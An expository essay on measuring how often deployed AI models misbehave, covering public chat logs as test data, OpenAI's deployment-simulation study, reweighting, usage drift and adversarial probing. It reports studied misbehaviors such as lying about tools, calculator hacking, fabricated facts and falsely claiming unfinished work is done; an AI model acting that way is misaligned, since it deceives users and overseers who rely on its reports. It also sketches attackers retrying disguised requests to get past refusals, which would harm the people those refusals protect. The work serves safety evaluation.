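LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a demonstration site for the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) puts the number of separate IP addresses at up to 210,000. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), LMSYS users came mainly to evaluate models, while WildChat's conversations are closer to everyday needs. The LMSYS release has no timestamps or user identifiers, so researchers cannot correct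 for repeat users or tell early conversations from late ones.

*How2Everything* sorted both logs with the classifier instructions from OpenAI's 2025 study. The table shows the categories with some of the largest differences.

| Category | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, fitness and beauty | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
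| Programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Questions about the model | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

Across all 23 categories, each log's total variation distance from ChatGPT's profile is 0.32, meaning nearly a third of its conversations would have to change category to match. The two logs are also 0.26 apart, so neither is just a noisier version of the other. Some of the distance from ChatGPT may arise because OpenAI classified messages while *How2Everything* classified conversations.

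*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which is separate from OpenAI's study, classifies donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ShareChat, a public log, has longer conversations than WildChat, averaging 4.62 turns against 1.61, and keeps features such as citations and visible reasoning where the platform shows them. However, people choose which conversations to donate or publish, and they are probably less likely to share embarrassing or confidential ones.

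### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Outsiders can't check whether a public chat log predicts failures in real use, because they don't know the real failure rates. OpenAI knows these rates for ChatGPT, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests WildChat as a stand-in for the company's own traffic. OpenAI's researchers drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the share of flagged replies with the rate in ChatGPT after release.

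Forecasts had a mean multiplicative error of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. With an error of 2.44, a forecast of 10 flagged replies per 100,000 would mean a real rate of about 4 or about 24. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so this is weak support for a decision between two models.

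Outside evaluators also can't usually see a model's raw chain of thought, so the researchers graded misalignment again without it. The mean error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain.

A companion blog post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports higher errors for the same comparison, 3.6 with the chain of thought and 4.0 without it. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they ran the analysis on additional models. The post adds GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three. Adding these two models raised the average error by more than 40%, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that 2.44 will hold for the next model.

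About 95% of the WildChat forecasts in the post were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the paper's forecasts from private conversations, though those forecasts covered a slightly different set of models and misbehaviors. Forecasts from WildChat can therefore separate common failures from rare ones, but an individual forecast may be badly wrong.

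The largest errors came from six kinds of misbehavior that the researchers associate with agents:

- lying about tools;
- calculator hacking;
- fabricated facts;
- claiming to have finished work that is not done;
- promising to work in the background;
- concealing uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13 kinds. This figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so six kinds with errors of 37 or more would raise the average for the eight kinds of misalignment to at least 28. The post calls the 37-fold figure "raw", and it may come from rates without the small adjustment the paper uses to keep ratios finite when a count is zero. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six, so the weakness is real, but its size is unclear.

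WildChat did reproduce one agent-related failure, calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 engaged in about as often on WildChat conversations as it had with ChatGPT's users. The new model has a web browser when it continues an old conversation, so this failure can appear even if the log contains no tool use. A failure that depends on a long history of tool results can't appear this way. About 67% of the WildChat sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

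An outsider's own attempt would probably give less favorable results than this test, for three reasons. OpenAI ran the models with its full production safety software, which an evaluator using the API may not have. The paper raises the possibility that the log, which came from ChatGPT, predicts failures in OpenAI's models better than in other companies' models. And the real rates left out business customers and Codex, so a log that matches them moderately well could match the rates for a company's coding agents very poorly.

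Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained any misaligned behavior. For 11 of the models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that extends to serious misbehavior, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures such as made-up facts. In either case, the agreement concerns rankings, and nobody compared the rates with other companies' real traffic.

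### Reweighting a public log

OpenAI used a random sample of WildChat without adjusting its mix, which was 8.1% greetings and 1.1% health questions. An evaluator could correct for those shares by weighting each category's results by its share of real use divided by its share of the log. The evaluator would first have to sort the log using the published study's category definitions. *How2Everything* has released its labeled copies of both logs, which saves outsiders that step.

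Suppose an evaluator replays 100,000 WildChat conversations through a new model and looks for two kinds of misbehavior. The shares in this example are real figures from the table above, but the failure counts are invented.

| Category | WildChat conversations | Share of ChatGPT use | Weight | Disallowed sexual content | Unsafe health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, fitness and beauty | 1,100 | 5.7% | 5.18 | 0 | 20 |
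| Fiction | 6,000 | 1.4% | 0.23 | 60 | 0 |
| Everything else | 92,900 | 92.9% | 1.00 | 20 | 10 |
| **Per 100,000, unweighted** | | | | **80** | **30** |
| **Per 100,000, reweighted** | | | | **34** | **114** |

The reweighted rate of unsafe health advice is 20 × 5.18 + 10, or 114. Sexual content appears to be by far the more common problem before reweighting, but unsafe health advice appears to be after it. Moving only 4.6% of use from fiction to health accounts for the changes in both rates.

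The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each of the 20 health failures now counts as more than five, so the standard error rises from about 5 per 100,000 to about 23. With weights for all 23 categories, 100,000 WildChat conversations give about the same precision as 57,000 drawn from ChatGPT's own profile, if failures are rare and equally likely in every category. That loss is modest for a log that is free to collect, though repeat users and copied templates would reduce its value further.

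### What reweighting cannot repair

Weighting results from a public chat log by published usage figures can't make up for uses missing from the log. Yan and colleagues note that most public chat data are plain text, without uploaded photographs, scanned contracts or generated pictures. Multimedia makes up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages. If the log has no valid tests of that use, the upper limit on the overall failure rate can't fall below 7.8% without outside assumptions, because all of those messages could fail.

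The category labels can hide this gap. *How2Everything* classifies 6.1% of WildChat as requests to create an image, more than ChatGPT's 4.2%. An evaluator who reweighted the log to match ChatGPT would give these requests less weight, even though a text reply to one doesn't show whether a model would draw a disallowed picture. The same problem affects files, connected accounts, a model's memory of earlier conversations and long tasks with tools.

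Reweighting also assumes that a model's failure rate within each category is the same in the log as in real use. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 short programming questions and once in 500 long programming sessions. If 95% of the programming conversations in the log are short and the rest are long, the model's overall failure rate on programming in the log is about 2 in 10,000. If half of real programming conversations are long, the real rate is about 10 in 10,000, roughly five times as high.

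In the example, the reweighted figure of 34 for sexual content could also be too high. If WildChat's open access drew people who wanted explicit material, its fiction requests are probably more provocative than those in ChatGPT. A weight of 0.23 reduces how much fiction counts but leaves the same provocative requests in the sample.

Narrower categories would help, because requests within them are more alike. But splitting the 23 topics by ten languages and three conversation lengths would produce 690 categories. A sample of 100,000 conversations would average 145 per category, and many categories would be empty. The evaluator would also need each combination's share of real use, but providers mostly publish separate totals for topics, countries and age groups.

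The published shares are uncertain too. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares Australian WildChat conversations with OpenAI's Signals, but treats the comparisons as descriptive because the two sources differ in users, period and labeling. If an evaluator uses such shares as weights, the same differences affect the resulting failure rate.

Researchers have tested related corrections, but apparently not this one. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tries to use human ratings of one set of conversations to estimate how people would rate another. In one experiment, the first set came from people who were told to discuss controversial topics, and the second from people who were given no instructions. The data were partly synthetic, and the paper estimates ratings rather than how often a new model misbehaves.

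OpenAI could test reweighting with the WildChat replays and real misbehavior rates it already has. It would only need to add topic labels and recalculate the forecasts. If the mean error fell from 2.44 to near 1.75, the wrong mix of topics would explain most of WildChat's disadvantage. If the error barely changed, the disadvantage would come from differences within topics or from conditions missing from the log, and outside evaluators would need newer conversations rather than better weights.

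## How fast the way people use AI changes

A failure rate estimated from recorded conversations can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because of profile shift, a change over time in how often different conditions of use occur. In consumer use of ChatGPT, the mix of broad topics shifted by more than a fifth of all requests in a little over two years.

### Causes of profile shift

New users can change an operational profile even if existing users keep the same habits. According to the newsletter Latent Space, an Anthropic study found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from 25 minutes in September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. These runs became shorter when the number of users doubled early in 2026, then longer again after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The new users probably gave the agent shorter tasks, though the timing is the only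 evidence for this.

People also change how they use AI as they gain experience. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. It is hard to tell how much of such a change comes from learning. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's researchers acknowledge Claude's early users were probably more technical from the start. Those who still use it after a year have also probably settled on tasks it does well.

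New products attract new uses. Multimedia's share of ChatGPT messages grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, although OpenAI notes that the share had been rising all year. New products can also draw existing work away from older ones. Coding has been shifting from the Claude.ai chat service to automated programs that call Claude through the API, according to NeuronFeed. A programmer who switches may do the same work as before, but coding's share falls in the Claude.ai profile and rises in the API profile.

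Holidays, exams and news events can change use for a few weeks and then fade. The March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index covers only February 5 to 12, a week that coincided with the release of Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). A one-week sample can't separate ordinary February use from use by people trying out a new model.

A policy change can alter how people use a model or which conversations the provider can sample. A higher limit on free messages would probably give free users a larger share of traffic. A new privacy setting may change only the sample, so the measured profile shifts while real use stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists privacy updates among the reasons sampled traffic may differ from later traffic.

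### Two years of ChatGPT use

For OpenAI's Signals data set, a model classified a million messages for each month from July 2024 to September 2026, all sent by adults on consumer plans. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports the shares below from the data files. The last row covers the remaining topics, mainly information-seeking.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in percentage points |
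|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
| All other topics | 24.3% | 37.1% | +12.8 |

The total variation distance between the two months is 21.6 points. It would be larger if one of the topics in the last row had shrunk. The shift averages 0.83 points a month over 26 months. Almost none of it is due to chance, because the writing share has a standard error of only 0.04 points in a sample of a million messages. Some of it may be seasonal, because many countries have school holidays in July but not in September.

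In relative terms, small categories changed fastest. The share of media requests more than quadrupled, growing by an average of 5.9% a month. The share of technical help fell by about 4% a month. This doesn't mean people program less with AI, because the data exclude Codex, and some programmers have probably moved there. The number of technical requests may even have grown, which would have happened if total traffic more than tripled.

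OpenAI's first usage study shows usage changing at a similar speed. In the figures Social Media Today quotes from it, writing fell from 36% to 24% in the year from July 2024, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% and practical guidance stayed near 29%. The distance between the usage profiles at the start and end of that year is therefore at least 12 points, or one point a month.

The two data sets should not be joined into one series, because their figures differ for the same month. In July 2024, writing was 36% in the first study and 34.1% in Signals. If an evaluator compared practical guidance in the first study's July 2024 figures (29%) with its share in Signals for September 2026 (28.1%), it would seem to have fallen slightly, although it rose by two points within Signals. OpenAI used the same classifier instructions both times, so the difference probably comes from the sample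 or from the model that applied the instructions. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, also notes that the rise in information-seeking is smaller in Signals than in the earlier data.

The series can also help separate a change in who the users are from a change in what they do. The share of requests from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%, or 9.6 points, while the share of work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, or 19.4 points. Even if users with masculine names asked only about work and users with feminine names never did, the shift in names could explain only 9.6 of the 19.4 points, so at least half of the fall must have another cause. A change in the mix of countries is not the main cause either, because Rijo found the same changes in most of the roughly 150 countries in the data.

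### Changes that category shares miss

The same calculation does not yet work for the two 2026 editions of the Anthropic Economic Index described here. Coding made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in the March edition, according to NeuronFeed, and the share for code and technical work in the June edition was about a sixth. This doesn't show that coding halved in a few months, because the June edition sorts conversations by output. When someone asks why a program crashes, Claude's answer may count as an explanation rather than code.

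Some narrow categories grew quickly. The Decoder reports that sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API use between November 2025 and February 2026. Such changes barely affect the total variation distance when the categories are small. If each had started at 1% and doubled, only two percentage points of use would have shifted in total. The changes could still matter a lot for safety if automated trading systems fail more often, or at greater cost, than chats do.

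Use can also change within a category whose share stays the same. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% over that period. A coarse profile would put all these sessions in a single "programming" stratum. If more valuable tasks are also longer and harder, the stratum's failure rate will change even though its weight stays the same.

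### Releasing a model changes its own profile

When a model improves, people make requests they did not bother to make before. The profile used to test a new model therefore partly reflects the limits of the old one. Let p(x) be the probability of input x while the old model is in use, p′(x) its probability after the new model's release, and q(x) the new model's probability of failing on it. A test on old traffic estimates a failure rate of Σ p(x) · q(x), but the rate users experience after the release is Σ p′(x) · q(x).

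Machine-learning theorists call this kind of feedback performative prediction. For example, when a traffic app recommends an empty road, the road fills up if enough drivers follow the advice. In the theory, the distribution of data depends on the model in use. Roughly, repeated retraining on the latest data leads to a stable model if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If people react strongly, each release can make the previous tests out of date.

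Suppose people give an agent both short and long tasks, and it fails 2% of the short ones. Suppose also that the share of tasks that are long is 0.4 times the agent's success rate on them, because people stop delegating work that usually goes wrong. The old model succeeds on half of the long tasks and the new one on three quarters.

| | Share of long tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model in use | 20% | 11.6% |
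| New model tested on old traffic | 20% | 6.6% |
| New model in use | 30% | 8.9% |

The test forecasts a 43% fall in the failure rate, but the actual fall is 23%. If users had reacted more strongly and made long tasks half of all use, the failure rate would have risen to 13.5%, even though the new model is no worse at anything. The forecast error is smaller when the new model is only slightly better. If it succeeded on 80% of long tasks, the failure rate forecast from the latest traffic would be 7.4%, and the actual rate would be 7.8%.

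Productivity research faces the same feedback. METR (2026) discusses an estimate that Claude could raise output by about 17%, based on an 80% cut in the time needed for 11% of tasks. The estimate weights tasks by how common they were before AI. METR notes that people who do more of the tasks AI makes faster would gain more than this, though it suspects that the estimate is too high for another reason. In a report on its survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. A profile of the researcher's earlier work might not include such a task.

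METR has also compared Claude Code use before and after a model release. Anthropic chose the sampling window, in April and May 2026, to include the release. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the tasks actually took. Anthropic reports a preliminary finding that newer models save considerably more time. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. METR is still completing its write-up.

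In earlier work on 5,305 transcripts from seven members of its staff, METR (2026) defined the time savings factor as the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it. This factor can rise because the model works faster or because people bring it different tasks. Suppose a researcher has nine hours of work that AI can't speed up, plus a dashboard that takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI. The factor is 10 / 9.2, or 1.09. If the researcher then decides to build ten dashboards, the factor is 19 / 11, or 1.73, although AI is no faster at any task. To measure a new model's contribution between two periods, METR would have to weight both by the same mix of tasks. The change in the mix is the useful result for an operational profile.

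### Variation within a single release

Misbehavior rates can also change while the same model stays in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares how much the rates of tracked misbehaviors varied during each GPT-5-series deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

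The researchers caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the deployments. These changes could have affected the model's behavior even if people's requests stayed the same. Chance probably contributed too. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, a week's sample of 20,000 conversations should contain one case on average, but 37% of such weeks would contain none and 8% would contain three or more. The finding therefore doesn't isolate the effect of profile shift, but it does show that a rate measured in one week may not hold in another, even for the same model.

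Old prefixes caused little of the error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but that test did not include a product that let people do something new.

### Personal agents

Personal agents are a recent example. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

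Older chat logs contain many requests for help with writing an email but few, if any, cases of an agent deciding to send one. Replay is also harder for agents that act unprompted, because a prefix ends with a user message, and an agent that notices a bill and pays it may not have received a message. The tester would have to start from some other event, such as the arrival of the bill.

Developers can test such an agent on invented tasks before release, but they have to guess how common each task will be. A staged release gives them real traffic while the number of users is still small. If the agent completed 30,000 random tasks from the first group of users without a failure, the 3/N rule would support a claim that it fails on less than about one task in 10,000 for that group. The claim may not hold for the next group. People who pay for an expensive plan are probably more experienced with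 AI than those who join later, and may connect different accounts.

### How long an estimate lasts

Suppose a developer measures the rate of serious failures in an assistant when it is released. Tasks that use a person's accounts make up 2% of use and fail 50 times in 100,000, while everything else fails twice in 100,000. The overall rate per 100,000 is

0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.96

The developer publishes this figure and says the real rate will be at most 1.5 times as high, or 4.44. If the share of account tasks is s, the rate is 2 + 48s, so it reaches the limit when s is 5.1%. How soon this happens depends on how fast the share grows.

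| Growth of account tasks | Months until the rate reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points a month | 6.2 |
| 5.9% a month, like media requests in ChatGPT | 16 |
| Doubling every three months, like sales outreach and trading in Claude's API | 4.0 |

These times assume that the developer measured the failure rates exactly. If both rates were 20% higher than measured, the time in the first row would fall from 6.2 months to 3.1. An error of that size is typical for an estimate based on 25 failures, and observing 25 failures at this rate takes about 845,000 tests. A developer who runs fewer tests can tolerate less change in the profile.

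### Recent or long sampling windows

The OpenAI researchers drew their conversation prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal changes. They later concluded that recent traffic might have given better forecasts, and the variation within deployments also suggests this. But if changes to the system prompt caused that variation, newer conversations would help only if the replay also used the current prompt.

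Recent conversations match current use better, but a shorter window contains fewer failures. In the example, the rate rises by 0.24 per 100,000 each month if account tasks gain half a point a month. An average over the last W months is therefore too low by 0.12W. The variance of the estimate is 2.96 / (N · W), where N is the number of conversations sampled each month, in hundreds of thousands. The expected squared error is

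2.96 / (N · W) + (0.12W)²

It is smallest at a window of 4.7 months if the developer samples 100,000 conversations a month, and at 2.2 months with a million.

The developer can also measure each category's failure rate on several months of prefixes, which provides more cases of rare kinds of use, and take the category shares from the latest month only. This works as long as the requests within each category have not changed much.

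### Testing for drift

A drift test compares the current category shares with those in the profile used to calculate the failure rate. Even if use has not changed, two random samples will differ a little. For seven topics of about the same sizes as ChatGPT's, chance alone produces an average distance of 0.13 points between two samples of a million messages, 0.41 points between samples of 100,000, and 4.1 points between samples of 1,000. ChatGPT's average shift of 0.83 points a month would be easy to detect with samples of a million, but with samples of 1,000 it would take about five months to equal the average difference due to chance.

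Narrow categories need much larger samples. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* for an earlier edition of Signals, which sampled 100,000 messages a month, warns that finer breakdowns are more variable. The October 2026 release described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. A million messages a month include about 322,000 work requests, an average of about 20 for each combination of activity and country, and many combinations will have far fewer.

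With large samples, by contrast, a statistical test will detect shifts too small to matter. A more useful alarm weights each change in a category's share of use by that category's failure rate, as in the formula for the error from a wrong profile. In the example, moving five percentage points of use between two categories that each fail twice in 100,000 does not change the overall failure rate. Moving one point from ordinary use to account tasks raises it by 0.48 per 100,000, or 16%.

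A developer who doesn't trust the measured failure rates of individual categories can set a limit on the total variation distance instead. The highest and lowest failure rates differ by 48 per 100,000, and the published limit allows a rise of 1.48 per 100,000. The overall failure rate therefore stays within that limit until about 3.1 percentage points of use have moved, whichever categories they move between. At the average pace of change in ChatGPT use, this would take 3.7 months.

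The developer should check for changes within topics as well as drift in the mix of topics. The rising value of Claude Code tasks, for example, would not appear in topic shares. Conversation length, the number of tool calls and the mix of languages are easy to measure and would reveal some of these changes.

### Re-estimation and expiry

When the shares of use have changed, the easiest update is to apply the new weights to the old failure rates, which the developer can do every month. This update can't detect a change in the failure rates themselves, so the developer also has to run its graders on new traffic from time to time. Deployment simulation already includes one such check after release. Repeating it would reveal both a shift in use and the effect of a new system prompt. Reaching 25 failures each time would again take about 845,000 replies, so a developer might repeat the check every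 few months and update the weights in between.

A developer who publishes a failure rate should also state when it expires. For the assistant in the example, the developer could publish the sampling dates, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the category shares behind the figure of 2.96. The figure would expire after six months, when account tasks pass 5% of use, or when the total distance passes 3.1 points, whichever happens first.

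New tools need a stricter rule, because the developer may not know how often requests that use them fail. If every such request failed, they would use up the allowed rise of 1.48 per 100,000 once the new tool accounted for one request in 68,000. A popular tool could reach that share within hours of its launch, long before a monthly drift test. The claim should expire on the day the tool becomes available, unless the developer limits the claim to use without the tool.

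## Rare, severe and adversarial conditions

Usage-based testing weights each condition by how often it occurs, so a developer can keep a failure rate up to date and still miss the failures that matter most. Software engineers debated this weighting in the 1990s, and much of what they said applies to AI models.

### Usage testing against coverage testing

In coverage testing, testers choose cases so that every line or branch of the code runs at least once, however rarely users reach it. Mills thought this a poor way to make software reliable. Using Edward Adams's data on nine IBM products, he calculated that repairing the next fault found by usage testing raises the mean time to failure about 30 times as much as repairing the next one found by coverage testing.

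Adams had grouped the faults by how often each one causes a failure. Mills averaged the data across the nine products and calculated each group's share of the failures.

| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 months (5,000 years) | 33.2% | 0.8% |
| 19,000 months | 28.2% | 2.0% |
| 6,000 months | 18.7% | 3.9% |
| 1,900 months | 10.6% | 7.3% |
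| 600 months | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| 190 months | 2.5% | 17.1% |
| 60 months | 1.1% | 23.6% |
| 19 months | 0.5% | 34.2% |

Mills assumed that coverage testing is equally likely to find any fault, so a third of its repairs remove faults that cause a failure every 5,000 years. Usage testing finds faults in proportion to how often they cause failures, so a third of its repairs remove faults that cause a failure every 19 months. The average benefit of a repair is the sum of each fault group's share of the repairs multiplied by its failure rate. In Mills's units, this is 77.3 for coverage testing and 2,306 for usage testing.

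He also describes an operating-system team that relied on coverage testing for weeks while the mean time between crashes stayed in seconds. The team then reluctantly ran users' own work for one weekend and fixed the errors it found, and the mean time rose to minutes.

The factor of 30 was calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it compares the improvement from repairing one fault found by each method. Mills accepts that coverage testing may find more faults in error-prone software. If it found them 30 times as fast, the two methods would improve the program at about the same rate. The advantage of usage testing also shrinks as testing proceeds. Without the two groups of faults that cause failures most often, which contain only 1.6% of the faults, the same calculation gives a factor of 8.

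Boris Beizer, who wrote widely used books on testing, was the most outspoken critic of Mills's method. Beizer (1997), in *Cleanroom process model*, agreed with much of cleanroom engineering but objected to its attack on every kind of testing except random usage testing. He thought discouraging programmers from testing their own units of code had "promoted dangerous malpractice". The University of Washington's lecture slide *Counterclaims* lists more of his objections, including that good models of use are especially hard to get.

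Beizer also pointed out that inspections and coverage tools had become mainstream while cleanroom had not. Popularity is weak evidence of which method works better, but the evidence for cleanroom is limited too. The University of St Andrews' *Cleanroom experience* states that reports of cleanroom's success have come mostly from its developers and that there are no known recent reports of its use. Mills cites a controlled experiment with 15 student teams at the University of Maryland, in which the teams using cleanroom produced more reliable software than those using traditional methods. But the cleanroom teams also verified their code by mathematical argument, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of usage testing.

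Whittaker and Voas (2000), in *Toward a more reliable theory of software reliability*, called the operational profile incomplete, although Whittaker had helped to develop Markov usage models. They wanted reliability estimates to account also for the application's complexity, the tests' effectiveness and a fuller description of the operating environment. A defender of usage testing could reply that the 3/N rule gives the same limit however complex the program is. The criticism is stronger when the profile is wrong or incomplete, because a complex program has more untested conditions in which it could fail.

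### What targeted testing can and can't establish

Path coverage is one form of partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes and try a few from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared partition testing mathematically with random testing and found that it had little advantage unless the classes were narrow and based on failures the tester expected. The ideal class contains only inputs that fail or only inputs that succeed, so one test is enough for the whole class. But a tester who knew that every class was like this could prove the program correct without running it.

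They nevertheless considered partition testing the only way to address catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that they first appear in service, when it is too late to prevent them. Testers can look for such failures deliberately, for example by working backward from an accident to the events that could cause it, in a diagram called a fault tree. Once the testers have repaired what they find, however, passing the same tests is not evidence that the system is free of other failures. AI developers face the same limit when they train a model on the prompts that a red team used to break it.

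Later work qualified these results. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, concluded that some of the earlier findings against partition testing were incorrect. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much effort systematic tests can take to design before random testing becomes more efficient.

An example from Frankl and colleagues shows how much depends on the tester's guesses. A program has one large fault that causes a failure in one use in 100, and five small ones that each cause a failure in one use in 1,000. The overall failure rate is 15 per 1,000 and the target is 10, so the tester must find either the large fault or all five small ones. With six tests available, a debug tester divides the inputs into six groups, each containing one fault, and runs one test in each. The test aimed at the large fault finds it only 1% of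 the time.

| Method | Finds at least one fault | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Debug testing, always finds each small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, finds each small fault 70% of the time | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, finds each small fault 50% of the time | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Usage testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |

A debug tester with a 50% chance of exposing each small fault almost always finds something to repair, yet reaches the reliability target less often than a usage tester who usually finds nothing. A red team's success at finding failures is therefore weak evidence that users will see fewer of them. Frankl and colleagues accept that usage testing can't meet very strict reliability targets, but they doubt that debug testing can under realistic assumptions.

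### When some failures cost more than others

The comparisons so far treat a failure that loses a customer's data like one that misplaces a comma. Mills's scale of seriousness runs from correct data in the wrong format up to a program that stops unexpectedly or loses data. The usual way to combine seriousness with frequency is expected harm:

expected harm per use = Σ p(h) · q(h) · c(h)

As before, p(h) is stratum h's share of use and q(h) is its failure rate. The new term, c(h), is the average cost of a failure.

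As a made-up example, suppose one request in a million asks an AI agent to tidy up a company's only copy of its customer records. The agent mistakenly deletes the records in one of every 100 such requests, at a cost of $1 million each time. Other requests fail once in 1,000 times, and each failure wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time.

| Use | Failures per million uses | Harm per million uses |
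|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tidying up the only copy of the records | 0.01 | $10,000 |

The rare request accounts for one in every 100,000 failures but 91% of the harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an agent with these failure rates would delete the records of 25 companies every day.

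A random sample of 100,000 uses has a 10% chance of including the rare request and a 0.1% chance of including one that fails. A tester who sees no such failure will estimate the harm at about $1,000 per million uses, 11 times too low, while a tester who sees a single failure will estimate it at about $10 million, 900 times too high.

Testers can address this by deliberately sampling the rare request. For estimating harm, the Neyman rule for dividing tests between strata makes the number of tests in each stratum h proportional to p(h) · c(h) · √[q(h)(1 − q(h))], where p(h) is the stratum's share of use, c(h) is the harm a failure causes, and q(h) is the probability of failure. In the example, the rule assigns 76% of the tests to a request that makes up a millionth of use. With 10,000 tests, the standard error is about 12% of the true harm. Random sampling would need about six billion tests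 to reach the same precision.

Musa's extra test cases for critical operations follow the same reasoning. Fone Follower recovers from a hardware failure about once in a million operations, so a load test of 100,000 operations has a 10% chance of running the recovery. If the testers run the recovery separately 300 times without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of recoveries fail. This claim is separate from the estimated failure rate of the whole service, which these runs barely affect because a 1% failure rate in recovery would add only one failure per 100 million operations.

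A developer can choose the number of tests based on how much harm it will accept. To show that a critical use h adds no more than B dollars of expected harm per use of the system, the developer needs about 3 · p(h) · c(h) / B tests of h without a failure, where p(h) is the fraction of uses that are h and c(h) is the harm in dollars from a failure. For example, showing that deleted records cause no more than $1,000 of expected harm per million uses takes 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests have to vary as real requests do, because 3,000 runs of one script would show only that the agent handles that script.

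Nobody can measure c(h) as directly as p(h) or q(h), especially for a disaster that has never happened. If the cost of losing the records were $100,000 instead of $1 million, the two rows of the table would be equal. An average also gives one loss of $10 million the same weight as 10 million losses of $1, although the first may destroy a company. Frankl and colleagues suggest analyzing each level of severity separately, which avoids putting a price on failures. OpenAI did something similar when it reported severe and milder misbehavior separately for GPT-6 Astra.

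### Attackers choose their inputs

For ordinary users, p(x) describes how often each input arrives. An attacker looks for the input with the highest q(x) and sends it repeatedly. The relevant quantity is then the largest q(x) among the inputs that the attacker can find and send. After k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a certain way of disguising a request elicits a prohibited answer once in 50 tries, and nobody has used it yet. It adds nothing to the failure rate in use, but an attacker who discovers it has a 95% chance of success within 150 attempts. The provider can limit attempts by closing an account after ten suspicious requests. The attacker then has an 18% chance of success with each account and needs about 15 accounts to reach 95%.

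Attacks also spread. If the attacker posts the method online and one request in 10,000 begins to use it, the attack will add two failures per million requests. Testers could not have predicted this increase from traffic recorded before the post, because the model's weakness itself caused the operational profile to shift.

Production traffic already contains some attacks, and a random sample includes them about as often as they occur. But people devised those attacks against the old model, whose weaknesses may differ from the new one's. Replaying a logged conversation also stops at the new model's first reply, while a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else.

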